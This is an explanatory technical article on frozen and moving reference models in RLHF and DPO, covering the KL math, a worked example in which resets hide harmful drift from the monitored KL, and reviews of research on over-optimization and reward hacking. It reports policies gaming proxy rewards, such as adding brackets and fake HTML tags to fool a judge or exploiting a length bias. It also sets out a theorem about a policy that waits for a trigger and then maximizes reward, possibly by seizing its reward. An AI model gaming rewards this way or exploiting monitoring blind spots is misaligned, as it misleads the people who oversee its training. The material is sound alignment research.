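# Frozen and co-evolving reference models as anchors for training and evaluation

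## What a reference model does, and what changes when it moves

A reference model is a second model that developers use to restrain or measure changes in a model during training. It is usually a copy of a language model, saved just before reinforcement learning begins. Training pushes the original toward high-scoring responses, while a penalty pulls it back toward the copy. Developers can leave the copy unchanged throughout training (a frozen reference) or occasionally replace it with a newer version of the model in training (a moving, or co-evolving, reference). The penalty restrains how far the model moves from its starting point if the reference is frozen, but only how far it moves from the last replacement if the reference is moving. A model with a moving reference can therefore change a lot through a series of small steps that each incur little penalty. In practice, developers need to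 know when either kind of reference prevents a model from changing for the worse, and when it only keeps the change from showing up in the metrics they monitor.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and so to every whole response y to a prompt x. Researchers call this distribution a policy and write it π(y|x); here "the policy" always means the model being trained. Developers usually pretrain a model on a large body of text, fine-tune it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and then use reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes responses, something scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the typical reference as a snapshot of the model taken after SFT and before reinforcement learning.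 The snapshot receives no further training and only computes the probability of each token the policy wrote, but doing this for every training response still takes a lot of compute at scale.

The scores can come from a reward model, a rule or a judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they come from a reward model, a network trained on pairs of responses in which people marked the better one. For mathematics, a simple rule can compare the final answer with the known one. A judge is another language model with written instructions for grading. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) calls all of these proxy rewards, because each stands in for a true reward, the quality people want, which nobody can compute directly. A proxy reward can rise when the true reward does not.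 In one of the paper's runs, a small policy learned to raise its scores from a judge by adding superfluous brackets and made-up HTML tags, and those scores rose sharply after the policy's accuracy had already peaked. To measure such gaps, experimenters often use a larger "gold" reward model in place of the true reward.

A second model can do four jobs. Most often, it anchors a penalty, as in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of human preference training to language models. It can also be a teacher whose outputs the policy learns to match. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) points to an older example from game-playing agents, the "target network" of deep Q-learning, which is a slowly updated copy of the learner that provides it with stable targets. The second model can also be the judge just described,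 or the baseline for a win rate, which measures how often the policy's responses beat the baseline's.

A win rate can depend heavily on the baseline. Human raters preferred the summaries of Reddit posts written by Ziegler and colleagues' best model to the starting model's summaries 96% of the time, but preferred them to a copy of the post's first three sentences only 45% of the time. A penalty or a judge's score also depends on a second model as well as the policy. If that second model changes, the number can change even though the policy hasn't, or stay the same even though the policy has changed.

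### The penalty and its exact solution

The penalty needs a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The sum runs over all responses, and with natural logarithms the result is in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, points out, people speak of "KL distance" although the quantity is not a true distance. (Swapping P and Q changes the answer, for one thing.) Writing ρ for the reference, r for the proxy reward and β for the KL coefficient, the policy in RLHF maximizes

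J(π) = E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ ρ(·|x) )

where E averages over prompts and over the policy's own responses. A larger β means a tighter hold. Because the policy comes first inside the KL, the penalty is heavy where the policy puts probability on responses the reference finds very unlikely, and light where the policy has merely dropped something the reference used to say.

Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so training code estimates the KL by averaging log π − log ρ, or some variant of it, over responses the policy has just generated. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) examines several variants that give the right value on average and finds that some of them push the policy in a wrong direction, depending on where the code inserts them. One of these is standard in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models. The penalty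 may therefore not do what the formula says, even when the reported KL is correct.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective to work on optimal control in the mid-2000s. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's output varied and to stop the policy from leaving the region where the reward model is valid. In their story-continuation tasks, it was also part of the task itself, because the raters judged only style and the penalty was needed to keep the text coherent. Lambert reports a further reason from a 2026 study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, in which the loss of old skills closely tracked the KL between the starting model and the trained one (R² = 0.96). That finding is about distance from the starting model and does not carry over to distance from the current reference once the reference has moved.

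The objective has an exact solution, and most of what follows rests on it. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference:

π₁(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In terms of π₁, the objective for each prompt is J(π) = −β · KL(π‖π₁) + β · log Z(x). The last term does not depend on the policy, and the KL is never negative, so the best policy is π₁.

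The formula multiplies the reference's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Starting from the reference's odds, each extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to any other response by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Real training only approaches this solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no one enumerates the responses to a large language model's prompts, and that PPO (proximal policy optimization), the classic algorithm, is one approximate way to approach the maximum. Ziegler and colleagues measured the remaining gap on a task whose reward function they knew. It was still clear after two million training episodes, but longer training closed most of it. The formula therefore describes where a run is heading, and a run that stops early may look better or worse than that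 endpoint.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the exact solution around. If a reward determines the best policy, then a policy also determines the reward for which it would be best. Solving for r gives

r(x,y) = β · log( π₁(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The standard model of human preference, named after Bradley and Terry, says that a person prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ with probability σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Only the difference of two rewards appears, so the awkward Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that one can minimize on a fixed dataset of preferred and rejected responses, with no reward model and no sampling:

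loss = −E[ log σ( β · log( π(y⁺|x)/ρ(y⁺|x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻|x)/ρ(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

This is the DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues call the quantity β · log(π/ρ) the implicit reward, and the reference sets its zero point. The policy starts out equal to the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on each pair is log 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the policy favour the preferred responses more than the reference does.

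If someone now replaces the reference with the current policy, every implicit reward returns to zero and the loss jumps back to 0.69, even though the policy itself hasn't changed. From then on, both numbers reflect only what the policy has learned since the replacement. Comparisons of loss curves between a frozen and a moving reference have to account for this.

### Ways of updating the reference

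The frozen rule is the simplest. The reference is the starting model, ρ = π₀, from the first step to the last.

A reset replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy, ρ ← π, every u steps. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for shorter reasoning, which risks making it stop early and lose the ability to reason. A penalty for moving away from a periodically reset reference makes the change gradual. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses resets because, as the policy moved away from a frozen reference, the KL term came to dominate the loss and learning slowed. Resetting both the reference and the optimizer's internal state let training continue.

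Neither purpose requires the policy to stay near its starting point, and resetting the reference does not keep it there. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, say that their periodically refreshed reference controls each update but allows cumulative movement away from the initial model. Zheng, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation*, compare the penalty in the extreme case of u = 1, where the reference is always the policy of one step ago, to a speed limit. It limits the size of each step but not the total displacement, so a policy can drift steadily away from anything resembling valid video. They argue that a frozen reference has the opposite fault, because the best policy may lie far from the start and the penalty keeps training from reaching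 it. Their method combines the one-step penalty with a reference that is reset every N steps.

An averaged reference moves a little at every step. Its weights are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights θ:

θ_ref ← η · θ_ref + (1 − η) · θ

With η = 0.99, the reference averages the policy over roughly the last hundred steps, and with η = 1 it is frozen. Papers use different letters for this weight and apply it to different terms. Zhang and Ba put η on the old average, as here. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024), which applies both averaging and resets to DPO, puts α on the new policy. A larger α therefore makes the reference move faster, while a larger η makes it move more slowly.

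In training by rounds, the reference for round t is the finished model from the previous round, ρ = πₜ₋₁. Formally, this resets the reference once per round, but unlike in a plain reset, the new reference usually also helps generate the training data. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) describes SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) this way. Last round's model generates the rejected responses and also serves as the reference in the DPO loss, so it does two of the four jobs. The preferred responses are written by humans. The official SPIN code instead draws the rejected responses equally from the two previous rounds, but still uses only the latest round's model as the reference.

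Alami and colleagues wanted something between the frozen model and last round's, and used a geometric mixture of the two. It averages their log-probabilities, with weight α on the moving model:

log ρ(y|x) = α · log πₜ₋₁(y|x) + (1 − α) · log π₀(y|x) − log C(x)

C(x) again makes the probabilities sum to one. (The EMA averages weights inside the network, which in general gives a different distribution.) To see what a penalty toward this mixture does, write KL(π‖ρ) as the policy's average of log π − log ρ, substitute the line above, and split log π into α · log π + (1 − α) · log π. Collecting terms gives

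KL(π‖ρ) = α · KL(π‖πₜ₋₁) + (1 − α) · KL(π‖π₀) + log C(x)

The last term does not involve the policy, so it has no effect on training. A single penalty toward the mixture is therefore equivalent to two penalties, one with weight α on movement since the last round and one with weight 1 − α on movement since the beginning. The method reduces to SPIN when α = 1, and the reference is frozen when α = 0.

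### What repeated resets add up to

The exact solution shows where repeated resets lead. Suppose that each round of training reaches its optimum, that the reward function stays the same, and that the reference then resets to the policy. Each round multiplies the previous policy by the same factor:

πₖ ∝ πₖ₋₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ πₖ₋₂ · exp(2r/β) ∝ … ∝ π₀ · exp(k·r/β)

The sign ∝ means "equal up to rescaling". The final expression is also the exact solution for a reference frozen at π₀ with coefficient β/k. Ackermann and colleagues derive this result, which means that k resets at strength β give the same solution as one long run with a frozen reference and a penalty k times weaker. For example, ten resets at β = 0.3 are equivalent to one frozen-reference run at β = 0.03.

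For a reward that is either 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect), Bai and colleagues' version of the formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by e^(1/β) before rescaling. Each exact reset therefore adds 1/β to the log-odds of success. A policy that solves a problem 1% of the time has log-odds of about −4.6. Five resets at β = 1 raise them to about 0.4, which is a success rate of 60%. This is desirable when the reward can be trusted.

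The equivalence applies only to the end point of ideal training, not to the path taken to reach it. In their tests, Ackermann and colleagues found that it roughly held for the proxy reward but failed for the true reward.

By the same algebra, when the geometric mixture is the reference, each round keeps only a fraction α of the accumulated reweighting before adding its own r/β, so the total approaches a ceiling of r/(β·(1 − α)). With α = ½, the policy can never move further than it could with a frozen reference and coefficient β/2. Plain resets have no ceiling, and the policy ends up giving only the responses with the highest proxy reward.

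### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a vague one, a good one, and one that sounds impressive but is wrong. The starting model gives them with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, so the proxy is wrong only about the third response, which the starting model rarely gives. Each round of training uses β = 1, reaches the exact optimum, and then resets the reference to the trained model.

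| Resets | Vague | Good | Wrong | Proxy reward | True reward | KL to latest reference | KL to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0.08 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.268 | 0.598 | 1.46 | −0.33 | 0.30 | 2.49 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 1.81 | −0.70 | 0.15 | 3.67 |
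| 5 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 1.94 | −0.88 | 0.05 | 4.22 |

The KL to the latest reference is the policy's distance, at the end of each round, from the reference used in that round. Expected true reward rises from 0.08 to 0.14 in the first round, then falls to about −0.88 while the proxy keeps rising, a pattern known as over-optimization. By the end, the policy gives the wrong response 94% of the time.

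A developer using resets would normally look at two columns, the proxy reward and the KL to the latest reference. The proxy reward rises every round. The KL never exceeds about 0.30 nats, and in the last two rounds it falls to 0.15 and then 0.05. The run appears to be settling down, and in a sense it is, because the policy already gives the wrong response almost every time and has less and less room to change. Adding up the KL readings from all five rounds also understates how far the policy has moved. The sum is 0.91 nats, less than a quarter of the 4.22 nats between the final policy and the start, because KL divergences along a path do not sum to the divergence between its ends.

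Drift is any change in the policy away from its starting point. The example contains a lot of drift, most of it harmful, but drift is not harmful in itself. If the impressive response were really worth 2, the value the proxy gives it, every probability and KL in the table would stay the same, but the policy's expected true reward would rise from 0.11 to 1.94. With a frozen reference and β = 1, it would reach only 0.32. Drift is harmful when the policy loses true quality or a trait that people wanted to keep, and KL does not measure either loss.

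Hidden drift is drift that the monitored number fails to show. In the table, the KL to the latest reference hides it and the KL to the start reveals it. Freezing the reference does not by itself prevent drift. By the β/k equivalence, a reference frozen at π₀ with β = 0.2 leads to exactly the bottom row, wrong answers included, and only a large enough β could have prevented this. (True reward along this path peaks at 0.144, for a β of about 0.83, but that value can't be identified from the proxy or the KL.) A frozen reference does make the drift visible, because the penalty term in that run would be 4.22 nats, which might prompt someone to investigate.

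An averaged reference can produce the same false calm with no resets at all. Zhang and Ba work out how far such a reference trails behind the policy. If the reward's gradient g and the local curvature λ of the KL stay roughly constant, their equations make the gap settle at

a·g / (1 − η + a·β·λ)

where a is the learning rate. Once the gap is constant, the KL to the reference is constant as well, and on a chart it is a flat line. The policy meanwhile keeps moving, by (1 − η) times that same gap at every step. Its speed falls to zero only when η = 1, which is the frozen case.

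Developers can use different reference models for training and measurement. They can penalize divergence from a moving reference, so that training does not stall, and keep the original model on disk to measure the distance from it. This measurement takes extra forward passes on a sample of prompts and would have revealed the 4.22 nats in the example. But the distance is the same for the disaster in the table and the improvement in the altered version, so someone has to check the responses against something other than the proxy to distinguish them.

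## Reinforcement learning from human feedback with a frozen reference

Early experiments on human preferences brought the frozen reference into language-model training. Ziegler and colleagues adopted the penalty from work by Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue. In one run without the penalty, they trained a policy to continue stories in a positive tone, using a reward from a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. Given a passage about a woman's love for a man, the policy wrote the same nonsense twice, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly".

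With a fixed KL coefficient β, runs with different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference. Some experiments therefore set a target KL and adjusted β automatically by up to 2% per update, raising it when the policy was too far from the reference and lowering it when the policy was too close. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment.

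The penalty for moving away from the reference can keep a policy's text fluent without stopping it from choosing the worst kind of fluent text, as a coding error by Ziegler and colleagues showed. The error flipped the sign of the reward in a run that trained while the researchers slept, so training favoured whatever the labelers would have rated lowest. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language. The instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues called the result "maximally bad output".

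In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a model on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, then used it both as the starting point for reinforcement learning and as the frozen reference, an arrangement that later became typical. People preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

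### The case for freezing

The best argument for a frozen reference is that the reward model was never trained to score responses very unlike the ones people compared. In Ziegler and colleagues' simplest setting, every comparison was between outputs of the reference itself. Stiennon and colleagues drew their comparisons from a wider mix that included the starting model, the current policy and human-written summaries, but they also justified the penalty as a way to keep the policy from writing summaries too unlike those the reward model was trained on. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case for learned evaluators in general. Strong optimization moves the policy toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features come to dominate the score.

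The KL penalty suits this purpose because the responses it discourages most, those the reference finds very unlikely, are also the ones the reward model has probably never seen. The argument also explains why the reference should stay put. If the reward model doesn't change during training, neither does the region where its scores are reliable, and a reference that follows the policy out of that region no longer marks it. (Retraining the reward model on the policy's newer outputs would move the region instead.)

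To test the effect of weakening the penalty for departing from the reference, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with a range of β values against an early version of their reward model. They then asked people to compare the policies' summaries with the human-written ones. With light optimization, the summaries improved. With more optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

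The reward model also makes errors on text close to the reference, where the penalty is small. When labelers made small improvements to summaries, the largest reward model tested preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a second group of people. But when the improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. A policy can exploit this bias toward length without writing text that is improbable under the reference model.

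### Measuring over-optimization

Paying people to judge hundreds of policies is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

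They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n has a known KL from the starting model of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL between the policy and the starting model, they found that these curves fitted the gold reward:

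best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ for each method and proxy. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β is not the KL coefficient.) Both curves start at zero, rise to a peak and then fall. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gold reward returns to its starting level when d reaches e times its value at the peak. The policy has then lost everything it gained, at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. For best-of-n, this happens at 4 times the KL of the peak.

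Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10 nats. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so their curves fell more slowly. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, although they tried only these two sizes.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved from the start, not on β. The penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, which they compared to stopping an unpenalized run early. But at the same KL, penalized runs had a higher proxy reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the score a developer would see and the quality it was meant to measure. They warned that the result might be sensitive to the training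 settings.

The unpenalized runs were also restrained, because PPO itself discourages each update from moving far from a recent copy of the policy, which is in effect a fast-moving reference. Gao and colleagues noted that this slowed the growth of KL from the start and seemed to cause less over-optimization than the explicit penalty did, but they did not know why. Their experiment compared a moving reference alone with a moving and a frozen reference together, so it provides little evidence about what a frozen reference would do on its own. The result is consistent with the later decision by some developers of reasoning models to drop the explicit penalty.

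*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the curves to DPO and similar methods, using the reinforcement-learning formula. When GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold reward, the formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL. Over-optimization is therefore not limited to PPO or to methods with a separate reward network. Correcting for response length did not fix it and may have made it worse. Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with resets complicate the earlier finding about the penalty, because they suggest that the policy's path during training matters as well as its distance from the reference.

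KL is also a poor measure for comparing how much optimization different methods have done. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reached the same gold reward at a much higher KL than best-of-n. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward, and a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior a lot while adding little KL.

### How much a bad behavior can grow

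Suppose a developer does manage to keep the KL small. What does this guarantee about a particular bad behavior, such as a trick that fools the reward model? Let h₀ be the probability of the trick under the reference and h its probability under the policy. Sorting all responses into two groups, those that use the trick and those that do not, cannot increase the KL between two distributions. So if the KL is at most K,

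h·log( h/h₀ ) + (1 − h)·log( (1 − h)/(1 − h₀) ) ≤ K

With h₀ = 0.01 and K = 0.5 nats, the largest h that satisfies this is about 0.22. A trick that appears in 1% of the reference's responses can therefore appear in about 22% of the trained model's responses with a KL of only 0.5 nats. The table gives the largest h for each of several KL limits.

| Probability under the reference | KL 0.1 nats | KL 0.5 nats | KL 2 nats | KL 10 nats |
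|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 22% | 58% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 13% | 39% | 100% |
| One in a million | 1.2% | 5% | 18% | 76% |

Ziegler and colleagues set a target KL of 10 nats from the reference for positive sentiment. A KL that large does not limit how often the trained policy can show a behavior that the reference shows 0.1% of the time.

These are worst cases, in which all of the KL comes from making the trick more common, but ordinary training can produce them. If the proxy reward gives every response that uses the trick the same bonus over every other response, the exact solution from the previous section multiplies the odds of the trick by e^(bonus/β) and changes nothing else. Going from 1% to 22% multiplies the odds by about 28, which takes a bonus of about 3.3β, or about a third of a point of reward when β = 0.1.

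The KL that developers report is also an average over prompts, so a value of 0.5 nats could mean 50 nats on 1% of the prompts and no change on the rest.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a formal version for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check accepts or rejects each response. They define a hack as an incorrect response that the check accepts, and they assume the check never rejects a correct one. If training starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient, the penalized objective can never fall. The acceptance rate can never exceed 1, so

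KL(π‖ρ) ≤ (1 − A₀)/β

where A₀ is the acceptance rate at the start. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then limits the change in the probability of a hack:

|h − h₀| ≤ √( KL(π‖ρ)/2 )

If half of a policy's responses are accepted at the start, β = 1 guarantees a KL of at most 0.5 nats, while β = 0.1 guarantees only that it is at most 5 nats. Pinsker's inequality gives a looser bound than the two-group calculation. At 0.5 nats, it allows a hack that appears in 1% of responses to reach 51%, and at 5 nats it places no limit on the hack's frequency.

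Either way, the guarantee is relative to the reference. It keeps hacks rare only if they were rare to begin with and the KL stays small. It also limits the size of a change but not its direction. Moya and colleagues prove that no method relying only on the check's verdicts can guarantee, regardless of which responses are actually correct, that hacks become rarer without correct responses becoming rarer too. Suppose the check accepts two kinds of response, A and B. A could be correct and B a hack, or the reverse. The rewards, the reference and the penalty are identical in both cases, so training makes the same updates, and an update that helps in one case does harm in the other.

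This rules out a universal guarantee, but a penalty may still work well on a task where the reference happens to favour correct responses. To get a guarantee, Moya and colleagues add audits that check some of the accepted responses for correctness. In their language-model experiment, the acceptance rate rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the trend.

### Rewards with extreme errors

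The two-group bound limits how common a hack can become, but a rare hack can still dominate the average reward if its score is high enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and find that whether this can happen depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

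Suppose that, under the reference, the error has a heavy tail and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that raises this to 1%, and otherwise behaves like the reference, gains more than 10 points of average reward with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million, it needs them only once in 100,000 responses to gain as much, and the KL falls to about 0.0003 nats. The policy can therefore reach any level of proxy reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero, while the true quality of its responses hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

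The trick doesn't work when the error has a light tail. If the error exceeds x with probability e^(−x), raising the probability of errors above 1,000 to 1% requires a KL divergence of about 9.9 nats from the reference, and choosing a higher threshold doesn't reduce it. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true reward of the best policy grow without limit.

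Two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, seem to have light-tailed scores. Their scores for text written by a chat model followed a roughly normal distribution, although the larger model's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. The best string found in a direct search for very high scores was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence from the reference model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so more extreme errors may exist.

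Kwa and colleagues note that their theorem proves only that disastrous policies with a small KL exist, and that training may not find them. The problem cannot arise when the reward is bounded, as it is with the pass-or-fail checks of RLVR. But their light-tailed result predicts no over-optimization where Gao and colleagues observed some. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the proxy's errors depend on quality. In their example, the errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only among middling responses. The highest scores then go to middling responses with large positive errors, so strong selection on the proxy brings no gain in quality. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

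### References that imitate

The table's guarantees also depend on the reference giving bad behavior a low probability. A typical reference is trained to predict what people write, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a model can't be trusted to keep that probability low in unfamiliar situations.

Part of the problem is the direction of the KL. Training a model to imitate trusted people makes KL(people‖reference) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy‖reference) small, but keeping both small does not limit KL(policy‖people). Suppose people never take a certain action, the reference gives it a probability of 0.1% because it cannot rule the action out, and the policy matches the reference. Then KL(policy‖reference) is zero and KL(people‖reference) is about 0.001 nats, but KL(policy‖people) is infinite.

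Their main theorem shows how a policy could exploit this caution. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the people's behavior and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Suppose one program fits the data so far, and a second program adds an n-bit clause to it, predicting that after some event E people will search for the actions that earn the most reward and take them. The second program starts with 2⁻ⁿ of the first one's weight. If E has never happened, both programs have made identical predictions, so past data can't lower the second one's weight relative to the first's. The imitator must therefore leave a share of at least 2⁻ⁿ for the possibility that people will turn into reward maximizers after E. A policy that waits for E and then maximizes reward in this way has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most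 n bits, or about 0.69n nats.

That is the total for the rest of the policy's existence, however long it lasts. A 100-bit clause would add at most 69 nats, which is less than 0.001 nats per token over 100,000 tokens. The clause can be short if E is easy to describe, since "add up the rewards" is a very short program.

More training data barely helps. As the data grows, more of the simple events have already happened, so the simplest event yet to happen takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

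Real language models are not ideal imitators, and the theorem shows only that some reward-maximizing policy stays close to the reference. This is alarming mainly for systems capable enough that earning the maximum reward would mean taking control of the reward itself. To test the mechanism in practice, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning, using the base version of Mixtral-8x7B as the reference. The reference still gave some probability to simple behaviors, and the policy exploited this, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports the claim about cautious imitators, but it does not test whether reward-maximizing policies are simple in practice, which the theorem also requires.

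They reject replacing KL with another measure. Total variation distance, the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event, does worse even when the reference imitates people perfectly. They would instead change the reference to an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain what a person would do. In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version is impossible to compute and they had no way to test it.

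### A tighter hold before online training

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that a policy that starts closer to the reference is easier to corrupt later. One would expect the opposite if the reward model is reliable near the reference. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B with DPO on a fixed set of general preference data, setting β to 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each copy with online reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics problems, using its own DPO checkpoint as the frozen reference. The proxy reward came from three small reward models, and the true reward was the share of correct final answers.

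To measure hacking, they divided each reward by its value at the start of online training, subtracted the true reward from the proxy, and added up the positive gaps over the run. The total was 31.1 for the copy constrained most loosely in offline training, 43.0 for the middle one, and 145.8 for the one constrained most tightly, more than four times the total for the loosest.

The evidence for the paradox is weak. Three results fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, and the paper reports no repeat runs. The strength of the penalty in online training also depended on β, so the comparison does not isolate the offline stage. The measure is a bigger problem. The gap was mostly negative, and it reached about −3 million in the run with the smallest β, probably because the first measured accuracy was zero, which left only a tiny constant to divide by. Any later correct answer would then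 make the gap hugely negative, and the total counts negative gaps as zero. The run with the smallest β may look safest only because of how the total is calculated.

Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a large β makes the policy's outputs less varied and pushes them into areas where the reward models are unreliable, but this explanation is also poorly supported. The three copies had almost the same entropy, a measure of variety, at about 0.81 to 0.82. According to the paper's own proof, entropy rises with β, which is the opposite of the suggested effect. Responses from the high-β copy were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data, although the three reward models disagreed about them more (an average spread of 2.09, against 1.80 for the low-β copy). If this last result holds up in larger experiments, it would count against the case for freezing, because staying near familiar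 responses would not make a reward model's scores more reliable.

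## Updating the reference during preference optimization on a fixed dataset

DPO also over-optimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the frozen reference. Their method, Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO), moves the reference toward the policy while training continues on the same fixed set of preferred and rejected responses. They make the same change to two methods related to DPO. IPO (identity preference optimization) replaces DPO's loss with a squared distance from a target margin, and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) uses the idea from psychology that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

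### How preferred responses become less likely

The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, not on how large either one is. Suppose the reference gives the preferred response a probability of 0.20 and the rejected one 0.10, with β = 1. Training could then end in either of these places:

| | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
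| Preferred rises | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Both fall | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.18 |

Both outcomes make the preferred response ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is the same. But in the last row the preferred response has lost half its probability, and that probability has gone to responses nobody rated. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities toward zero.

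There are several explanations. According to *DPO-Shift* (2025), the two responses in a pair are often so similar that pushing one down drags the other with it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points to the logarithm in the loss, which makes cutting an already small probability very rewarding, so the rejected response can dominate training whatever happens to the preferred one. In an experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single step on a single pair worked as intended, but it also made similar responses more likely. Over a large dataset, such spillovers may add up to a fall in the preferred responses. None of these causes depends on the reference being out of date, so a fresh reference need not remove them. (*DPO-Shift* leaves the reference alone and shrinks the rejected response's reward instead.)

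Gorbatovski and colleagues start from a different argument, which they take from earlier work by Rafailov and others. Averaged over responses sampled from the reference ρ, log(π/ρ) equals −KL(ρ‖π), so it must fall as the policy π moves away from ρ. The preferred responses probably become less likely too, because developers usually fine-tune the reference on them, which makes them resemble its samples. The fall could come entirely from the rejected responses, but in practice both kinds usually become less likely.

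### The curvature argument

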